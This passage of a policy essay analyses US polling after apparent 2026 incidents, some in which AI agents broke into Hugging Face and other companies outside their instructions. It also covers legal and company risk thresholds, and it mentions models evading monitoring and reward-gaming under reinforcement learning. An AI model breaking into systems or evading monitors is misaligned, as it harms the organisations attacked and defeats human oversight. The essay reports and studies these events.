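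Quinnipiac's question is the best available measure of that. If the September survey had about the same margin of error as the March one (3.3 points), the true change lies between a fall of almost seven points and a rise of almost three. After Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face, the other breaches and the warnings from Anthropic's staff, Americans were at most slightly more likely than before to think AI would harm them in their daily lives.

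The September figure does not fit a continuing trend either. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the share grew by about a point a month, a rate that would have brought it to 61 per cent by September, but it was 53. Two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the question is about daily life, which an attack on a software platform hardly affects, so someone could be far more afraid of a catastrophe in September than in March and still give the same answer.

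Gallup's eight-point rise was probably not a reaction to the summer's events. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* had reported the result by 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, so Gallup had almost certainly done most or all of its interviews beforehand. The rise also returned the share who thought AI did more harm than good to its 2023 level of 40 per cent. It was part of a worsening of opinion that Quinnipiac also found over the same year, especially among adults under 30, whose share with that view rose from 36 to 47 per cent. Worry about job losses is a likelier cause than hacking, since 79 per cent of Gallup's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

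In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was the highest since the question was first asked in March, but the three-point rise from August could be due to chance. Both polls came after the Hugging Face disclosure, so comparing them can test only the effect of the September warnings. Those warnings had reached most respondents, since 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

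### Numbers that should not be compared

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 9–13 October found that 57 per cent of Americans considered AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is 18 points higher than the 39 per cent in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll three weeks earlier, but the difference is not reliable evidence of a rise because the polls asked different things. About half of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the October poll chose good or bad.

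Differences between pollsters are also easy to mistake for changes in opinion. In May, 71 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). In late September, after the summer's events, 64 per cent told AP-NORC the same, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The two organisations recruit and question people differently, so the seven-point gap is not evidence that opinion changed, and Americans had probably not become less worried over the summer.

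Even polls taken at about the same time can disagree. Quinnipiac found in March that 65 per cent of respondents opposed a local AI data centre, while Annenberg's survey in February and March found 49 per cent. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed one, and 30 per cent did.

The range is wider still for fear of extinction. Polls within a month of each other put the share of Americans who were afraid of it anywhere from 33 to 73 per cent, depending on the question and which answers were counted. In the ABC poll, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction. In a survey by the research firm Public First for Politico on 13–15 September, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks that figure down into 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per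 cent who saw a moderate one. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Support for stopping AI also depends on the question's wording. In the Politico survey, 48 per cent favoured a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered more choices, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people in a poll of 16–18 September wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the country needed it to compete with China.

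### Support for rules came first

The public already wanted regulation before the summer's incidents. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure, 77 per cent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI rules. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent said the government was not doing enough, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. In Annenberg's July survey, 68 per cent said there was too little regulation and 22 per cent were content with the current amount. On a very similar question in ABC's October poll, the figures were two-thirds and 22 per cent.

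If two-thirds of people already want more rules and do not get them, the obstacle cannot be a lack of agreement. It could be that people favour regulation but vote on other issues, such as the price of food. A catastrophe might then matter mainly by making AI a higher priority for voters. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing a poll with colleagues from the magazine The Argument, wondered what would make AI matter more to voters and worried that it would take a crisis. His colleague Lakshya drew a comparison with abortion politics. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it.

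There are signs that AI had become a higher priority by the autumn. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that in late September 71 per cent of those surveyed preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. But the question mentioned only guardrails, so the result doesn't show what voters would give up to get them, and there is no earlier figure for comparison.

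### Left and right

After mass shootings, American legislatures tend to follow the position their majority party already held, but the votes on anthrax were almost unanimous because neither party had an existing position. AI in 2026 was somewhere between these cases, as opinion had begun to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

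However, Republicans and Democrats differed more over how worried to be than over what to do. In the ABC poll, majorities of both parties thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, at 54 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats. In mid-September Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, the right-wing former Trump adviser, appeared at the same Washington forum to demand action. When AP-NORC asked adults which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent trusted neither, and those who chose a party split almost evenly.

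If the station attack had happened that autumn, a vote like those on anthrax would still have been possible. Such a vote will become less likely if the gap between liberals and conservatives keeps growing.

### What polls without a control group cannot show

The study of mass shootings and gun laws could compare states that had a shooting with states that did not. No such comparison exists for the summer of 2026, because the whole country heard the same news. In the same months, people were also arguing about data centres, worrying about jobs and watching advertisements for the 3 November midterm elections. Even a clear jump in September could have come from any of these.

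Poll results that stay flat are no easier to interpret. Gallup had found attitudes improving until 2025, so without the incidents, polls might have shown a recovery. Changes in different groups can also cancel out, and an average can obscure a change in one group. YouGov's figure for liberals, for example, rose by 19 points while its figure for conservatives did not change.

Annenberg's summer poll came close to being a natural experiment, which would have been much better evidence. It split its sample into two groups, interviewing 652 people from 16 to 28 June and 668 from 7 to 19 July. If OpenAI had made its disclosure between the two rounds of interviews, or if the second round had started two weeks later, similar people would have answered identical questions just before and just after the news. With groups of that size, though, a difference would have had to be about seven points to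 be distinguishable from chance. The poll would have detected a change as large as the one in 2023 but missed most smaller ones.

All these surveys are also American, so they cannot show how people reacted in Australia, where agents broke into systems too, or in countries that build no advanced AI.

### What governments did

By early December governments had made more promises about AI than laws:

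- **Data centres.** New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres by August, according to Annenberg. These measures bind the companies that want to build.
- **The White House accord.** On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord is voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).
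- **The task force.** On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Its creation did not in itself oblige companies to do anything.
- **Bills in Congress.** Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Members of both parties offered other measures, but Pointer judged in October that none was likely to advance soon, with Congress away before the elections. Anthropic had been circulating a draft of its own, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).
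- **The Paris Call.** On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).
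- **The UN appeal.** On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). It was a request, and no country has to answer it.

The only binding measures on this list concern data centres, the one subject on which Annenberg had found a large shift in opinion. That may be a coincidence of timing, or it may be because legislators respond more readily to complaints about noise and electricity bills than to a hacking incident few constituents experienced. State officials can also refuse a permit without resolving any disagreements between the United States and China.

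The accord sets deadlines for companies to have an auditor, and anyone can check whether they have met them. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, which risks the loss of independence that Barkett and colleagues warn about. None of the deadlines had passed by 5 December, so it was too early to know whether the companies would meet them. Meanwhile, some AI companies had begun to discuss limits on how capable their models should become.

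### "Hoax" and "guardrails"

On 14 September, while the resignation and the calls for a slowdown were in the news, Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He signed the accord on 29 September. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he conceded to foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

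He stopped denying that the risk existed but continued to oppose laws that would force companies to reduce it.

The polls gave the president a reason to act. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and his party faced an election in weeks. But if votes had been his only concern, he would probably have lost interest after the election on 3 November, and the White House set its deadlines a month after that.

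The order of events suggests that the break-in at Hugging Face was not enough alone. Two months after OpenAI disclosed it, Reuters/Ipsos reported that little federal action had followed. The accord came nine days after that poll ended, and within weeks of the first calls for restraint from the heads of the leading companies. A president who rejects activists' warnings can ignore a break-in at a company most voters have never heard of, but it is harder to call a danger imaginary when the people selling the product say it is real. If so, company leaders matter more than either Kingdon's theory or MIRI's tests suggest, though a single case is weak evidence.

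### Turning point, or one more thing explained away

David Krueger is among those who see 2026 as a turning point, because he thinks concern has grown very fast since January. Politico's journalists saw their own survey as a sign of "an emerging tech-skeptical realignment of American politics", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Although MIRI has doubts about warning shots, it was saying by the autumn that the global conversation had begun.

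Kenneth Rogoff treated the July incident as a serious warning but blamed human error, much like the debunkings that the *Breakthrough Journal* describes. Sanders complained in September that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. In 2025, Holly Elmore had predicted this kind of reaction.

The two sides are partly describing different people. The turning point is easiest to see among company executives, researchers and, to some extent, the president, who all said things in the autumn that they had not been saying in the spring. It is hard to see in the answers of ordinary Americans, most of whom were already worried and wanted rules, and even harder to see in federal law. Krueger could fairly reply that a change among the powerful matters more and that legislation takes time, since the summer's incidents were less than five months old in early December. Sceptics could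 answer that the same executives kept releasing models.

The accord's fate should help to settle this. If the companies have real auditors in January and Congress then turns the minimum standards into law, the summer will look like the start of lasting change. If the deadlines slip and nobody outside the industry notices, it will look more like the period after ChatGPT's release, when a burst of policymaking had little long-term effect.

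### A test without deaths

The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face killed no one. Most people had no account with the platform, and unlike the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the break-in did not stop people from buying petrol. Such incidents resemble near misses, which experiments suggest can reassure people as easily as alarm them. The lack of change in polls after that summer is therefore weak evidence that the public would be indifferent to sixty deaths in a station.

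The incidents also differed from the station attack, which would have three human culprits. In the summer's breaches, the agents acted outside their instructions, so the developers were the natural people to blame.

Even after months of news about agents that attacked without being told to, 52 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents. The CBS poll found the same order. An attack by someone using a chatbot would match the more common fear, so people might readily accept that AI had played a part.

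They might also be less surprised by it. In October 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, so another break-in would confirm what they expected. The ABC poll's published results on high risks covered hacking, jobs, dependence on AI, inequality and extinction, but not poison gas or engineered disease, so they cannot show whether an attack with either would shock people.

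## Whether lines drawn in advance can turn gradual gains into events

Graphs of a warming climate made more impression on people when they showed whether a lake froze than when they showed rising temperatures. Some laws and company policies on AI rely on a similar effect. Officials or executives pick a point on a slow trend and agree in advance how to respond when AI reaches it. Reaching that point then becomes an event with a date, and the agreed response gives people a reason to pay attention.

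A threshold can be based on the harm AI has caused or on what AI can do. Fifty deaths is a harm threshold, which is crossed only after people have died. The ability to help a novice make a biological weapon is a capability threshold, meant to prompt a response before anyone tries to make one.

### More than 50 people in one incident

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from "a single incident", according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a crime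 or cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or escaped its developer's or user's control, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The station attack would seem to qualify because it killed sixty people with a chemical weapon. A bombing with the same death toll would not, even if the bombers had consulted a chatbot at every stage, because the list does not include ordinary explosives. But the station attack would probably still fall outside the law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including later fine-tuning. A model that amateurs can run on their own machine has probably been trained with far fewer.

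New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. That version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California had already lowered its own threshold to 50 people from the more than 100 required in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The choice of 50 over 100 does not seem to rest on any principle.

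Large developers need the definition to know which dangers they must assess and plan for. Crossing that line does not automatically oblige anyone to withdraw a model. The more immediate duty is to report serious incidents, which California requires within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. New York will require reports within 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

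Fast reporting may matter more than the casualty figures. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The same report says Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Even these laws might not have required a report, because nobody was hurt. A report to a state office also doesn't inform the public, and an incident is less likely to become a focusing event if officials learn of it weeks before the public does.

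### Five attacks under the line

Suppose five groups carry out gas attacks in one year, each with help from an advanced model.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or seriously injured | 45 | 40 | 48 | 44 | 47 |
| Running total | 45 | 85 | 133 | 177 | 224 |

None of the five attacks reaches California's threshold, although together they harm more than four times as many people as a single attack that would. If legislators used a twelve-month total instead, the second attack would bring the total past the threshold. Someone would then have to add up the harm from separate attacks, but the groups might have used models from five different companies, none of which would know of more than one attack.

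A total that included ordinary bombings would also have to be reduced to account for attacks that would have succeeded without AI. In the invented figures used earlier, AI made the difference in 3 of every 13 successful bombings. Applying that fraction to these casualties gives 224 × 3/13, or about 52, so the total would pass fifty only with the fifth attack. When the total passes fifty therefore depends heavily on an estimate that investigators could dispute for years.

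Terrorists are unlikely to plan around a Californian definition. But a government might plan around a line drawn in advance, much as Assad's forces mostly used chlorine in small attacks after the American "red line" and the deal over Syria's sarin.

### Company thresholds, and how they changed

AI companies set most capability thresholds themselves. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with their own. Under these policies, a company tests each model for dangerous abilities and holds back any model that reaches a threshold until it has matching safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to trigger Anthropic's third level of protection, because evaluators thought it might help novices make biological weapons.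 The model had crossed a line on one of the most feared forms of misuse, at a time that could be dated, and Anthropic released it with the safeguards applied.

The company had also moved a line it set in 2023, when it promised to define its fourth level, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached the third. By May 2025 it had set general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

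Anthropic made a bigger change to its policy in February 2026. The original had committed the company to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with published goals on which the company grades itself, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

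A company that revises its commitments may be improving them rather than backing away from them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so companies should publish rough "if-then" commitments early and keep improving them. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the questions they left open, rather than at the lack of rigour in early versions.

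That is a good defence of a line that moves because the tests have improved, but in February Kaplan justified the change by pointing to competitors. Barkett and colleagues proposed treating a policy change that follows a competitor's moves as a sign of normalisation, and this change fits that description. Kaplan's reasoning is hard to fault, since one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on. It also means that a company acting alone is least likely to keep to its line when competition is closest.

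### "Met" on the strength of a forecast

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because models might then improve faster than anyone can make them safe. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at about double a baseline pace.

On 2 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it might soon reach this threshold, based on internal measurements and what it expected of its next models. It did not think any existing model had crossed the line. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had not noticed an earlier large acceleration in its own research in time, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Few observers could be better placed to see a gradual change than a company watching its own staff and models, so this failure is a strong argument for fixing lines in advance. It is also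 a reason to doubt that companies will always see when they have crossed one.

Three days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had spent weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, published its own estimate. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval includes 2, so the scores alone did not show whether the pace had doubled. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thought the threshold had probably been crossed already, in a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders could not easily check, because Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development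 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to treat the threshold as met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* points out that the change did not necessarily reflect a new technical discovery. The date marks a decision about how to interpret the evidence. Counting expectations makes sense if the aim is to act before the danger arrives, but a forecast is even harder for the public to picture than a benchmark score.

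Nine days later Anthropic went public in the largest share offering on record, raising $81 billion. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It would also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

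It is unclear whether the threshold caused any of this. McCandlish had promised new safety measures together with an account of where Anthropic stood against its policy, which suggests a connection. But Amodei said only that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard, and he had been calling for a slowdown since September. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

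AI can also cross a famous line with little public notice. For decades people had treated the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, as a major milestone. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls that when AI passed the popular version of the test, "daily life just kept going". Nobody had agreed in advance to do anything in response. Anthropic's threshold did have consequences attached, but few people other than investors reading an amended securities filing were likely to come across it.

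### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI wants developers to agree on a shared line. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that they use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

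perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model that always gave it one in two would have a perplexity of 2.

Developers usually track the logarithm of this number, called the loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki put it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45. Over these small steps, models went from holding a fluent conversation to transforming cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. A line on this scale can therefore only prompt developers to stop and look, because it cannot mark the point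 where a particular danger begins.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would accept evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The test at the first threshold would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes that Pachocki's version had left out what developers would have to achieve, how anyone would measure it and who would check.

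Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. His main objection was that loss describes only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it far more capable without changing the loss. He compared OpenAI's published figures with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

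| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan added that developers could easily game the measure, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to pursue high scores. Companies also measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so their figures are not comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

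Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but the numbers in the table are hard to dispute. They are evidence against a limit based on loss alone, though Altman and Brockman wanted to use loss alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's list also combines several measures: capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before companies use new models to build their successors. A combination is harder to game, but it lacks the appeal of a single number that everyone can watch.

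He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. California and New York use that figure to decide which models their laws cover. Because the technology has become more efficient, some of the most capable models in the world may now fall below a line that legislators drew in 2025 to catch the most capable models, depending on how regulators count later fine-tuning.

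### Powers in reserve

Advocates of "radical optionality" accept that nobody can say in advance where the danger begins. They argue that governments should make sure they can act quickly and forcefully on AI, without yet committing to do so. In their July statement, employees of AI companies similarly asked for tools that could slow AI development if necessary, Fortune reported.

Amodei's proposed law would go further. An expert agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or use of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has set itself, and the agency could extend the wait. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, so the agency would still face the disputes over measurement, but it could change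 a bad measure without waiting for a legislature.

Powers held in reserve would shorten the most uncertain part of the response to an attack. If a minister could already suspend a hosted model, nobody would have to draft a bill before public attention faded. But someone would still have to decide to use the power, probably against the wishes of a large industry and possibly under a president who opposes robust regulation. A government could also misuse it against companies it disliked. Powers that officials rarely use can lose their defenders, as the American chemical plant programme did.

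A threshold could make the decision harder to avoid. Legislators might give the agency a month after a threshold is crossed to either act or publish its reasons for not acting. The scoring system for the world's most important banks is stricter because its consequences are automatic. Regulators can make them automatic because they broadly agree on how to score a bank.

None of these powers would reach the model on the station attackers' laptop, because they had already downloaded it.
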